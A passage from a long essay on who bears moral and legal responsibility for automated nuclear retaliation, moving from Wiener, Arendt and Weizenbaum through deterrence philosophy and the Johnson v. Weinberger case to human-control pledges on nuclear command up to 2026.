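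His argument would apply to the false alarm of 3 June 1980, when officers needed three minutes and 12 seconds to cancel the alert. Had the bombers and missiles been wired to respond within two minutes, the officers would have had the same doubts but too little time to act on them.

One of Wiener's examples was a program that learned to play draughts well enough to beat its programmer, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM. Samuel replied in *Science* in September with an article labelled a refutation in its title. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argued that, barring a rare malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not been put in. Any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's or follow from them by rules that the programmer also specified.

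Samuel was right that a machine's purposes come from people, at least for the programs of his day. This is a good reason to reject the idea that a computer can relieve anyone of blame, since any guilt attached to those purposes belongs to people too. But Wiener had not said that the machine would want anything. The driver in his example hits the wall even though the car has no will of its own. A programmer can write every instruction himself and still produce something he never intended, as the moonrise alarm at Thule showed a few weeks after Samuel's article appeared.

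Wiener's 1960 claim was about effect, and in his 1964 book *God & Golem, Inc.* he added one about motive. He wrote that people who worship gadgets admire their speed and accuracy, but that many also want to avoid personal responsibility for a dangerous decision by placing it on chance, on superiors whose policy they cannot challenge, or on a device they don't fully understand but take to be objective. He compared this to castaways drawing lots to decide whom to eat first, and to issuing blank cartridges to some members of a firing squad. He predicted that the official who pushes the button in the next atomic war would ease his conscience in the same way.

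The firing squad is a better example than anything in Anders, because someone designed its procedure to make killing easier to bear. It shows that institutions can do this, but not that a nuclear command ever did. Wiener seems to have known the difference, since he wrote that this motive was "harder to establish in any concrete case" than the desire for speed, and he did not name a case.

### Rule by nobody, and programs without authors

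Hannah Arendt, who had been married to Anders in the 1930s, saw a similar evasion of responsibility in offices without computers. In *The Human Condition* (1958) she described bureaucracy as "rule by nobody", and in *On Violence* (1970) she argued that it was the most tyrannical form of government. The victims of a king or a ruling party at least know whom to accuse, but a large bureaucracy passes each decision through so many bureaus that no one can be asked to answer for it.

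Her mechanism is political, in that it concerns whether outsiders can find a person to hold to account. An official in such a system might feel terribly guilty without making that any easier. Nobody needs to have planned the result, either. One could object that nuclear command is the opposite of rule by nobody, since American procedure gives the decision to one president, whom everyone can name. The description better fits the years of preparation, when committees and contractors settle the president's options.

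Arendt refused to let this excuse the individuals involved. When Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the transport of Jews to the death camps, stood trial in Jerusalem in 1961, the defence presented him as a small cog. She answered in *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963) that a court turns cogs back into human beings, because it asks the accused what he did and why he went on doing it. On her account, the system hides responsibility but does not remove it. She was equally hard on the civilian strategists, who were usually criticised for being cold-blooded enough to think about the unthinkable. In *On Violence* she said the trouble was that "they do not think". They made assumptions about a future war and, a few pages later, took them for facts.

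Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist, brought the argument back to computers. In the mid-1960s, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary, who had watched him write it, soon asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. He wrote *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) partly because he was alarmed at how readily people believed the program understood them.

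Joseph Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* separates deciding, a calculation that one can program, from choosing, which depends on the judgement that comes from having lived a human life. Weizenbaum thought that we ought not to accept a computer's answer to some moral and political questions, even if it could produce one.

Weizenbaum's account of how responsibility disappears is more technical than Arendt's. Teams of programmers build a large system over many years, adding patches as problems turn up. By the time other people rely on it, most of the original programmers have gone, and nobody who remains understands the whole. Weizenbaum wrote that such systems have in effect no authors. If no living person can explain half a million lines of code, there is nobody to argue with about whether a rule in it is right. Samuel had assumed that the machine carried out a programmer's intentions,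 but Weizenbaum argued that after enough years and patches there may be no such programmer.

Weizenbaum also had an example of a senior officer using a computer as an excuse, which neither Anders nor Wiener had provided. During the Vietnam War, the Pentagon's computers produced false records that hid the secret bombing of Cambodia, and senior officials who read the reports believed them. When the deception came out, Admiral Thomas Moorer, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained that the military had become "slaves to these damned computers", although people had decided to bomb Cambodia and had used computers to conceal it. Moorer made this excuse afterwards, and the Pentagon had not bought its computers in order to have something to blame. The example is therefore evidence of how people used computers, but not of why they built them.

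Weizenbaum thought the belief that technology is inevitable did even more harm than the programs. Someone who thinks nobody can stop a technology does not have to ask whether he should help build it. Weizenbaum called this belief "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience" and added that there are always people who act.

### "Almost complete reliance"

In October 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, published *Strategic Computing*, a plan to spend about $600 million over five years on machine intelligence. It called for three demonstrations: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help an admiral manage a naval battle. According to the plan, existing computers were too inflexible for unpredictable situations, in which commanders still had to rely on people. It gave defence against nuclear missiles as an extreme example, where systems would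 have to react so fast that "almost complete reliance" on automation was likely.

This is good evidence of intent because it comes from the people asking for the money. It gives speed as the reason and doesn't mention sparing anyone a decision. In the same passage, the plan acknowledges that the factors affecting such decisions would be very complex and unpredictable. It therefore proposes to rely most heavily on machines in a situation where, by its own account, they had so far been of limited use.

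On 25 April 1984, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee heard witnesses on President Reagan's missile shield, including Robert Cooper, the director of DARPA, and George Keyworth, the President's science adviser. They acknowledged that a computer might have to activate the defence because people would be too slow. Senator Paul Tsongas asked whether anyone had told the President that he was "out of the decision-making process". Keyworth said that he certainly hadn't. The Los Angeles Times reported the exchange the next day.

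Senator Joseph Biden worried that an error might provoke the Soviet Union into a real attack, and he began to describe a case in which the President himself made a mistake. Cooper interrupted to say that they might have the technology "so he couldn't make a mistake". Biden replied that Cooper had convinced him that he did not want Cooper running the programme.

Cooper's remark expresses distrust of a president's judgement and faith in a machine's, a motive that few officials put on record, but he made it off the cuff, in a quarrel, about a system that did not exist. The decision in question was also to fire at missiles in flight. Launching defensive weapons by mistake might have been very dangerous, but it would not in itself have been a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Nobody in the exchange said that the President would be glad to be rid of the decision, and the senators plainly thought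 that he ought to keep it.

Computer scientists supplied much of the opposition. Several of them in and around Palo Alto, California, had formed Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility in the early 1980s, and Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman wrote the group's critique of *Strategic Computing*. They argued that the plan encouraged false confidence in programs that would face situations nobody had foreseen. A British counterpart, Computing and Social Responsibility, worked with Henry Thompson on his article about the moonrise. Thompson noticed that a planner can answer objections by granting that no human could do the job in the time available and saying that a computer will do it instead. Few people on either side of the debate know what computers can do, so nobody can easily contradict the planner.

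Thompson also pointed to the apology from a bank or a shop that "the computer made a mistake". The computer did its arithmetic correctly but applied a rule where it did not fit, and a person chose that rule. The apology is an everyday version of Moorer's complaint. Customers accept it because they have no way of finding out who chose the rule.

### A computer before the judges

Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, sued Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger over launch on warning, with backing from Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility. His main complaint was that launch on warning would leave a decision for war to a machine. The district court dismissed the case in July 1984, and he appealed. *Johnson vs. Weinberger* (1985), a transcript of the hearing at the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit on 10 July 1985, shows three judges trying to work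 out what exactly Johnson claimed was unconstitutional.

Johnson's lawyer, Claudia Brisson, argued first that only Congress can declare war. Launching missiles in response to an electronic warning, before anyone had confirmed that hostilities had begun, might start a nuclear war by mistake, and Congress would have had no say. She cited a Senate report of 3,703 routine conferences to evaluate signals from the warning sensors in 1979 and the first half of 1980, or nearly seven a day. She also argued that the Constitution gives the conduct of war to the President, who may not delegate his discretion to a computer. She accepted that Congress could remove the first objection by approving the policy, but said it could not remove the second.

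John Penrose, for the government, argued that the issue was whether a court should be dealing with launch on warning, not whether it was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the Supreme Court's pro-slavery ruling of 1857. He relied on *Baker v. Carr*, a 1962 Supreme Court case that lists the marks of a "political question", which judges must leave to the other branches of government. He said that military and diplomatic affairs belonged to the President and Congress, and that Congress had approved whatever capability existed by paying for it. When he added that a missile launch would be limited in time, a judge replied that it would be "very limited in time for everyone".

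Penrose also argued that a submarine off the coast could hit Washington in three minutes, or perhaps 90 seconds in another year, and that under Johnson's theory the Constitution forbade the country to prepare a response. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated a longer time, but the difficulty was real. One judge thought the ability to respond might be a powerful deterrent. The judges also heard that machines make mistakes, and one said every machine does, including cars.

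A judge restated Johnson's theory more clearly than his lawyer had: if a computer would launch the missiles with no human involved at the time, then the decision to install the system was itself a decision to fight a nuclear war if certain signals arrived. That decision was in effect a declaration of war, made in advance and without Congress. Penrose said he was not sure this was the theory. The judge's version is consistent with Samuel's view that the machine has no intentions of its own, and it places the human decision at the moment of installation. On this view, people are still responsible even if nobody is involved when the missiles launch, though lawyers would still have to say whose decision it was.

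The case ended without an answer. In November 1985 the appeals court upheld the dismissal on a different ground from the district court's. The Los Angeles Times's *The State* (1985) reported that the court found no evidence that the government had officially adopted launch on warning, and that federal courts may not issue "advisory" opinions on policies that might never exist. Brisson had wavered on this point. When a judge asked whether she was alleging that the capability already existed, she said yes, then said it was openly threatened and possible, and then said the complaint might need amending.

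The official vagueness meant to keep Soviet planners guessing therefore also protected the policy from the judges. Nobody has shown that officials kept it vague to shield it from the judges. The case also produced no evidence about why anyone wanted automation, because the government never had to answer Johnson's factual claims, which the judges had to assume were true for the appeal.

### Fisher's volunteer

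Roger Fisher, a negotiation specialist at Harvard Law School, had already proposed a very different remedy. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* for March 1981, he imagined a president discussing nuclear war with his staff as an abstract question and approving a numbered plan in military jargon. An officer follows the President everywhere with the case he needs to order a launch. Fisher suggested putting the code in a capsule implanted next to the heart of a volunteer, who would carry a butcher's knife. To fire the missiles, the President would first have to kill the volunteer himself, leaving "blood on the White House carpet".

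When Fisher described this to friends in the Pentagon, one of them was horrified. The friend said that having to kill someone would distort the President's judgement and that he might never push the button.

Fisher and his friends evidently agreed that a president who had to look at one victim would be less willing to kill millions of others. They disagreed about which president would be judging badly, the one with the knife or the one with the numbered plan. Anders had called for exercises to stretch the moral imagination until it matched what people can do, but admitted that he could not say how to perform them or whether they would work. Fisher's proposal is such an exercise for one person, the president, at the only moment when it would count. It relies on the president's reaction to a single death, and Anders thought people could still feel deaths in small numbers.

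The proposal was not based on an experiment, and one remembered conversation is weak evidence about the Pentagon. The remark suggests at most that someone who knew the launch procedure thought it useful that the procedure kept killing at a distance. It doesn't show that anyone designed the procedure for that purpose.

The scheme could weaken deterrence if an enemy counted on the President's reluctance to kill the volunteer. With the payoffs in the earlier two-move game, however, an attacker would have to be almost certain of that reluctance, and few would be so sure of what a president would do after losing several cities. The scheme also would not restrain generals with pre-delegated authority to fire.

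## Is anyone to blame for what an automatic retaliation does?

Fisher wanted a president to kill one person by hand before killing millions from a distance. Automatic retaliation is the opposite extreme, because nobody has to act when the killing starts. In a hypothetical case, a leader switches on a device at time 0. The device will fire her country's missiles if its sensors register a nuclear attack. An attack comes at time 1. At time 2 the device kills millions of civilians in the attacking country, and nobody can stop it.

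The leader may well be dead by time 2, but we often blame the dead. The case is hard because blame normally requires control and knowledge, and at time 2 she has neither. The people who ordered the attack had both at time 1, but they did not build the device. The leader might be to blame for the deaths, for the risk she took at time 0, or simply for her willingness to have millions of people killed. A leader whose device never fires took the same risk without killing anyone.

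### A threat that is right to make and wrong to carry out

Philosophers approached this problem by considering threats that people would have to carry out themselves. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagined a nation that sees the threat of nuclear retaliation as its only reliable protection. Spies or leaks would probably expose a bluff, so the nation must really intend to retaliate. It also knows that retaliation would be wrong. Retaliating would punish the guilty leaders and stop them from dominating the postwar world, but it would kill many millions of innocent people and might produce enough fallout to destroy humanity.

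The argument for making the threat anyway is that it lowers the expected number of deaths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack would kill 100 million people and retaliation another 100 million, and that a sincere threat lowers the chance of attack from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. Without the threat, the expected number of deaths is 10 million. With it, the expected number is 1 per cent of 200 million, or 2 million, so the threat saves 8 million lives on average. But if the attack still comes, carrying out the threat kills another 100 million people without saving anyone.

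Kavka assumes only that we should do whatever has the best expected consequences when a disaster is at stake, people would otherwise probably suffer serious injustice, and we run at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. Even this assumption leads to three odd conclusions. First, it can be right to form an intention to do something that one knows would be wrong. Second, a rational and morally good person cannot form such an intention, because she sees conclusive reasons against the act and is not disposed to ignore them. Third, it may therefore be right for a good person to corrupt herself, perhaps through re-education that leaves her vengeful enough to mean a threat to retaliate.

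These conclusions conflict with the principle that it is wrong to intend to do wrong, which Kavka admits is hard to give up. A man who resolves to kill his neighbour at the next insult seems nearly as bad as a murderer, even if the insult never comes. Kavka answers that deterrent intentions are unusual because the nation forms its intention so that the occasion for retaliating will never arise, and it may have no wish to retaliate.

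Some critics condemn nuclear deterrence on this principle. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, names among them the philosopher Anthony Kenny, who reasoned from the wrongness of using nuclear weapons to the wrongness of deterrence. *Deterrence and Deontology* contends that this kind of argument misses what troubles the people it has persuaded, and that they could give it up and still oppose nuclear deterrence. An automatic device helps show why this might be so. It could free the leader of any intention to retaliate, but the people her missiles target would be in as much danger as before.

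### What the machine seems to solve

A defender whose threats nobody believes can pass control of the retaliation to someone or something else. Kavka lists three candidates: people known to be eager for revenge, machines that retaliate automatically, and the defender's own future self, suitably corrupted. With a machine, the defender can remain a good person. She hands over control expecting this to save lives, and when the time comes to retaliate, she does nothing. She never has to commit the wrongful act of retaliating, or even intend to.

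Finkelstein (1999), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, explains why automation makes such a difference. A person who must carry out a threat first decides to make it, then decides whether to act on it after it has already failed. If a machine carries it out, a single decision at the start covers both steps, so the hope of preventing an attack can count in favour of the whole arrangement.

One can also argue that the leader does not intend the deaths. Her threat deters the enemy because they believe the device would kill, and the killing itself adds nothing to that deterrence. If the device jammed after an attack, she might be delighted. Cogley (2017), in *Fortifying the Self-Defense Justification of Punishment*, makes a similar point about automatic punishment, where the device's owner foresees the harm it does but does not intend it.

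This does less to free the leader from blame than it seems to. Kavka contrasts a driver who risks killing someone by accident while speeding a sick person to hospital with a mild-mannered youth who risks becoming a deliberate killer by joining a violent gang. The leader's case differs from both. She need not become a killer herself, but her device would not kill by accident, because it is built to kill. If the man with the rude neighbour had wired a gun to go off at the next insult, few of us would think better of him because he did not fire it himself. We would think worse of him if the gun were also bound to hit everyone else in the street. The leader has a far better motive, which may justify what she did. But she still needs a justification for setting up the killing at time 0, whether she intended the deaths or only foresaw them.

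### Machines that punish

Two American philosophers had used automatic devices to justify ordinary punishment, and the leader might try to borrow their arguments. Quinn (1985), in *The Right to Threaten and the Right to Punish*, argued from the right of self-protection, which he thought allowed people to threaten wrongdoers with punishment, including through devices that identify offenders and punish them mechanically. Quinn held that using these devices would be morally equivalent to having a system of punishment, and that if the threat did not violate the offender's rights, carrying it out does not either.

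*The Doomsday Machine* (Alexander, 1980) describes a satellite that detects every crime and reads the criminal's state of mind. If he knew that the act was a crime and had no excuse, the satellite destroys him with a ray, even for deliberately overstaying a parking space. Everyone knows about the satellite, and nobody can call it off. Most people at first think this punishment is excessive. Alexander then describes a burglar who telephones a householder, says he has a weak heart, and asks him to leave his valuables in plain sight so that the search won't kill him. The householder hides them anyway and comes home to find the burglar dead. Few people think the householder punished the burglar too harshly.

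Alexander concludes that a harm can be just even if it is more than the victim deserves, provided the victim had no right to do the act that triggered it and had adequate warning. The offender has then made a bad but fair gamble and lost. Alexander accepts some startling results. For example, a sheriff who wants 500 sunbathers off the courthouse lawn may set a machine gun to start firing in five minutes, tell them so and leave.

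Critics have focused on both men's inference that if a machine may carry out a threat, a person may too. Finkelstein objects that this assumes away the hardest problem, which is how to justify a separate choice to do harm after the threat has failed. Farrell defends some violence of this kind in *Justification of Deterrent Violence*, but concedes that it is not at all obvious how having warned people makes it right to harm them. Alexander declined to settle the matter, but remarked that if the objections to people carrying out the punishment were sound, they would be a reason to leave the job to "monsters or Doomsday Machines".

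Our leader doesn't need this disputed step, because she uses a machine throughout. Her difficulty is with the victims. Alexander's satellite kills only people who knowingly broke the law after a warning, and he programmed it to spare anyone with an excuse. The civilians who die at time 2 did not launch an attack. They may have heard the warning, but most could do nothing about it, so they took no gamble.

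Cogley discusses a case from the philosopher David Boonin that is much closer to nuclear retaliation. Boonin imagined a state that punishes offenders' children as well as the offenders, and so deters enough crime to save five innocent people for every child it harms. Boonin thought that a theory basing punishment on self-defence would have to approve. Cogley replies that self-defence only allows us to shift an unavoidable harm onto the person whose wrongdoing made it unavoidable, so it does not allow us to harm some innocent people to benefit others, even when the benefit is far greater than the harm. If Cogley is right, the leader cannot appeal to self-defence to justify killing the attackers' fellow citizens. She has to rely on the number of lives she expected to save, as Kavka's nation does.

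Even against the guilty, retaliation at time 2 comes too late to prevent the attack, though it might deter some other country later. Quinn denied that deterring others is enough to justify punishing an aggressor, because the state would then be using the aggressor as a means. Otsuka (1996), in *Quinn on punishment and using persons as means*, disagrees. But their dispute is about punishing aggressors, so neither view helps the leader much in justifying the deaths of bystanders.

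### Would a rational leader need the machine?

David Gauthier argued in the journal *Ethics* in 1984 that a rational person can carry out a threat of this kind. His first premise is that forming an intention is rational if it has the best expected results, including the possible harm from having to act on it. His second is that if it was rational to form the intention, it is rational to act on it when the time comes.

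In the earlier two-move game, a defender who could not intend to retaliate was certain to be attacked and lose 10. Suppose that a sincere intention to retaliate reduces the chance of attack to one in twenty. A defender who is attacked and retaliates loses 11, so the expected loss is a twentieth of that, or 0.55, and it is rational to form the intention. If the attack comes anyway, the defender would lose only 10 by doing nothing. By Gauthier's reasoning, the defender should still retaliate, because retaliation is part of the policy that offered the best prospects at the start.

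His second premise is the weaker one. Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, admired the article but sided with Kavka, who thought that one can have good reason to form an intention but no good reason to act on it. Kroon, in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, raises the possibility that a genuinely rational agent could not adopt senseless and destructive revenge as an aim, and so could not form the intention in the first place.

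Gauthier came to think that threats were different from promises. If I promise to help with your harvest after you have helped with mine, keeping my word can still leave me better off than if I had never given it. But if I make a threat and it fails, carrying it out leaves me worse off than if I had never made it. Finkelstein tries to show that Gauthier's theory can cover threats after all, but she admits that her argument will not appeal to anyone who rejects his account of promises.

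If Gauthier's 1984 argument is right, a fully rational leader doesn't need the device. She could sincerely threaten to retaliate, the enemy could believe her, and she would carry out the threat herself if attacked. If he was wrong, the device does something no rational leader would do when it retaliates, and it can be defended only by the good it was expected to do when it was installed.

Duncan MacIntosh, who had worked on Gauthier's problem, later defended automated weapons more generally. In a 2016 article on autonomous weapons and the rule of law, he argued that law and morality already resemble automata in some ways, and that machines need not share human biases and failings. He added that we already rely on agents we do not directly control, such as soldiers, police officers and judges. He concluded that sending a legally competent robot into battle is not very different from sending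 a soldier. In 2021 he went further and argued that morality would require autonomous weapons in surprisingly many situations.

The word "competent" is the weak point for our case. A device that detects flashes and ground tremors does not understand the law of war, and the rule it follows is to kill millions of civilians. Giving a soldier that order would be hard to defend. Unlike the device, a soldier could also refuse, and might have to answer for his conduct afterwards.

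### Tracing the blame to time 0

The opposing view starts from cases such as drunk driving. At the moment of the crash, the driver may be unable to brake in time, but we blame him because he chose to drink knowing he would drive. Philosophers call this tracing. A person can be blamed for a harm if, at an earlier moment, he had the control and knowledge that blame requires.

Criminal lawyers face a more deliberate version of the problem when defendants arrange to commit a crime in conditions that would normally justify or excuse it. The German literature calls this *actio libera in causa*, an act that is free in its cause. Finkelstein and Katz's *Contrived Defenses and Deterrent Threats* discusses such defendants and treats contrived defences and deterrent threats as two sides of one problem. The leader's case shows the connection. If she survives, she can truthfully say at time 2 that she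 could not have stopped the missiles, but she made this true on purpose because her threat depended on it.

Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, applies similar reasoning to military artificial intelligence. His example is a naval captain who loses her command after a negligent collision, even though she was asleep in her cabin when it happened. Filler holds that commanders can delegate a task to a machine without delegating responsibility for it. He thinks that when there is no time to intervene, responsibility moves "upstream" to the people who wrote the rules and set the limits. He warns that leaders may use layers of computation as a "moral car wash". But the naval example is mainly about the responsibility that goes with an office, and a captain can lose her command without deserving much blame. Whether the leader is to blame for the deaths depends on what she knew and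 chose.

A leader who set up an automatic retaliation made two choices at once. She threatened to retaliate, and she gave up the power to relent. The threat might be justified even if giving up that power was not. In the two-move game, even a small chance of retaliation was enough to deter an attacker. If the enemy already believed that she might press an ordinary button, she gained nothing by giving up the chance to spare millions of people.

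If the leader can switch the device off before an attack, time 0 extends past the device's installation, because she decides every day to leave it on. A successor who inherits the device and never reconsiders it has also made a choice, and so shares responsibility with whoever held office when the engineers installed it.

Tracing identifies whose decision to examine, but we still have to judge whether the decision was wrong. If the threat lowered the expected number of deaths from 10 million to 2 million, and nothing less dangerous would have worked, the leader may have acted rightly. It would then be unfair to blame her for the deaths as though she were a murderer. Filler, following the political philosopher Michael Walzer, would add that even justified violence leaves a "moral remainder" for which she must answer. If submarines or a surviving command post would have deterred the enemy just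 as well, she had no such justification, and I see no good reason to excuse her because a machine carried out the last step.

It is harder to say whether a leader whose device retaliated deserves more blame than one who set up the same device for the same bad reasons and was never attacked. Alexander points out that the harm people cause depends partly on luck, which most of us think should not affect what they deserve. On that view, the two leaders are equally to blame for the risk they created. Most people would probably still blame the leader whose missiles were launched more severely.

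### A true attack, a mistaken attack and a false alarm

If the attack at time 1 was deliberate, those who launched it are to blame for the people they killed and also bear much of the blame for the retaliation. Nino (1986), replying to Alexander, would perhaps have allowed the leader to go further. He argued that thieves who die in traps have caused their own deaths, relying on a rule from the legal theorists Hart and Honoré that the search for a cause stops at the voluntary act closest to the result. In ordinary self-defence that act is the defender's, so the defender causes the attacker's injury.

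Under this rule, a leader who retaliates by hand causes the deaths in the other country. If she leaves the job to a device, the last voluntary act is the enemy's order to attack, so the attackers cause the deaths. Automation would then change who killed the civilians, although the missiles and the victims are the same. This seems too convenient. Unlike the thief, who dies because of his own choice, the civilians die because of choices made by two governments. The attackers can also be fully to blame without reducing the leader's responsibility, because blame isn't a fixed quantity.

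A real attack might also be launched by a rogue officer or a technical fault, without any government having chosen it. Alexander's satellite would spare people who acted by mistake, but he acknowledges that simpler devices cannot make exceptions. A speed bump, for example, jolts both a reckless driver and someone rushing a patient to hospital. A fixed trigger also cannot hold back in the way Podvig expected living Soviet leaders to, and our leader can foresee this at time 0.

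After a false alarm there are no attackers to share the blame, so the last voluntary act was that of the leader, or of whoever last touched the equipment. The leader can truthfully say that she meant to answer an attack and never meant to start a war. She may also say that she could not have foreseen the particular fault. Nobody had expected the moon to set off the false alarm at Thule. But after Thule, anyone could foresee that something unexpected would sometimes look like an attack, so a leader can know she is risking a mistaken launch without knowing which fault would cause it.

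How much blame she deserves would depend largely on the trigger she chose. After the alarms of 1979 and 1980, connecting missiles to a single warning display would have been reckless, and choosing a trigger with conditions like Perimeter's would have been more careful. But no government could test either kind long enough to know it was safe. If her engineers had assured her that it was and had hidden a known fault, much of the blame would move to them. If nobody knew how large the risk was, more of the blame would stay with her, because she could have learned that by asking and went ahead anyway.

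### Does a fixed trigger leave a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 article about machines that learn. We normally hold the operator of a machine responsible because she knows how it will behave and can control it. A learning machine changes its own rules as it works, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that we cannot fairly hold either of them responsible, and that under our usual practices there is no one else to hold responsible.

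In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons. If a weapon that truly makes its own choices commits a war crime, blaming the programmers or the commanding officer seems unfair, because neither chose the act. Blaming the machine makes no sense if nobody can meaningfully punish it. Sparrow held that someone must be responsible for deaths in war, so he concluded that using these weapons would be unethical.

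A fixed trigger does not fit this description very well. Its rule at time 2 is the one the leader approved at time 0. If the rule is to fire when the sensors detect five nuclear explosions and the telephone lines are dead, she knows what will happen when both occur. She can't know when that will be, or whether the sensors will be right, but she would have the same uncertainty about a landmine. Sparrow's argument that the commander did not choose the act is much weaker in her case, because she chose it conditionally and the condition was written down.

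Some gap in responsibility remains, because people may set a rule that nobody understands. If a trigger depended on the kind of much-patched program that Weizenbaum described, the leader might know the official rule but not the one the program actually followed. Several people might also make small errors that are disastrous only in combination, and then perhaps nobody would deserve blame for the whole result. The same can happen when a bridge collapses, though, and we do not usually treat that as a special problem for moral philosophy.

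A system that learned to recognise attacks from past data would bring back more of Matthias's problem, because the leader could no longer read the rule it followed. The system would also have no past nuclear wars between two nuclear-armed powers to learn from.

Filler denies that any of these machines creates a gap in responsibility. He thinks any apparent gap is the result of an institution's choice or negligence. He points out that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, and that a computer may keep a better record of how it reached its answer than a frightened officer would. International law requires commanders to be able to reasonably foresee what a weapon will do, but does not require the weapon to have intentions. He argues that commanders who cannot foresee what a weapon will do should not use it, and are to blame if they do.

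This is a good answer to the claim that unpredictability excuses the people in charge. Someone who releases a tiger in a playground can't excuse herself by saying that nobody can predict tigers. But it may not fully satisfy someone like Sparrow, who asked who is to blame for the particular killing, because it blames commanders for a reckless decision to use the weapon. This difference hardly matters when the trigger is fixed, because the decision to use the weapon already specified the killing.

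Another reply accepts that someone must answer for the killing, but says it could be the machine. Cogley's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* (2023) answers Sparrow by arguing that engineers should make military robots responsive to moral considerations and to blame, and that they will one day be able to. Such robots would be blameworthy for their crimes, and we would have reasons to punish them. This reply does not help with a Cold War trigger, which could not respond to criticism. Making a retaliation device responsive to moral reasons could also defeat its purpose. At time 2, it might recognize that killing millions of civilians would no longer prevent anything, and hold its fire. An enemy who expected this would have as much reason to doubt the machine as to doubt the leader it had replaced.

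## Does keeping a person in the decision keep that person responsible?

Governments have mostly answered the fear of automated nuclear war by promising that a person will decide. Congress wrote such a promise into law in December 1987, three years after senators had asked whether the planned missile shield would leave President Reagan out of the decision. Its defence authorisation act for 1988 and 1989 barred federal agencies from developing a shield that could fire at missiles early in their flight without an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". The law covered only defensive weapons, and the appropriate level could have been far below the President.

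Nuclear-armed states made broader promises once artificial intelligence became a military concern. *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, described human control as "long-standing policy". The United States repeated its own promise that October in the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022). President Biden and President Xi of China jointly affirmed human control on 16 November 2024. A month later Congress added a statement of policy, which Hays quotes, to its defence act for 2025. The broadest text is the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution of 1 December 2025 that is not legally binding.

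Matching these texts to the five steps from sensor to silo takes some interpretation.

| Text | Operative words | Steps covered |
|---|---|---|
| Congress, 1987 | "affirmative human decision" | Decide, for missile defence only |
| France, the United Kingdom and the United States, July 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | All five, where an action is critical |
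| U.S. Department of Defense, October 2022 | A person "in the loop" wherever an action is "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" | All five, where an action is critical |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Decide |
| Congress, December 2024 | AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution" | Transmit and launch |
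| UN General Assembly, December 2025 | "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems" | All five |

In 2022, the three governments promised to keep human control over actions "critical" to informing and executing decisions to use nuclear weapons. Informing a decision includes detection and assessment, and executing it includes transmission and launch. But "critical" cannot cover everything that matters in these steps, because satellites already detect launches without anyone approving each reading. Presumably a person has to confirm what the sensors report before the President acts on it, but the governments did not specify this.

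The Biden–Xi wording covers much less than the American promise of 2022. It might permit the Office of Technology Assessment's hypothetical scheme of wired-in responses, since one could argue that a human had controlled the decision in advance. The American promise would rule the scheme out, because nobody would take part in executing the order.

The Assembly's resolution also has a gap. Its demand for human control applies to every nuclear command system, with or without AI. It also urges nuclear states to declare that their systems will "not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", but this request mentions only systems that integrate AI. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, takes AI here to mean systems trained on large datasets rather than those that follow pre-programmed rules. On that definition, the declaration would not cover the automatic trigger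 that Soviet engineers designed, though the trigger would plainly violate the demand for human control.

### Who voted for human control

The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the nine opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The United States, the United Kingdom and France voted against the resolution even though its preamble quotes assurances they had given.

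According to RSIS, they said the resolution ignored the possible benefits of AI for nuclear command. Russia thought the nuclear states should discuss the matter among themselves before the Assembly did. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the American delegation objected to a companion resolution on military AI because it might lead to a "global governance regime". None of these objections is an argument for letting a machine decide. The governments seem to have been defending their freedom to choose how they use AI, and a promise they made themselves leaves them more of that freedom than a UN resolution would.

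By late 2026 more governments had endorsed the principle in some form but had not agreed on a binding text. The treaty's review conference that year closed without an agreed document, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. South Asia Monitor's *Slow Drift Towards Catastrophe* reports that the first draft mentioned human control over nuclear weapons but the final draft did not. InDepthNews says only Russia had opposed the wording on AI in earlier drafts. In October India told a UN committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). In early December the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control, but WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations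 to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). After they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). "SI", or superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI. This is one official's account of a conversation about military decisions in general. Taken literally, the wording is also weaker than the 2024 affirmation, because it has the machine making the decision and only requires that a person be involved.

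None of the texts contains a matching promise from Russia, whose Perimeter system was reportedly still in service in 2018.

### Approving and deciding

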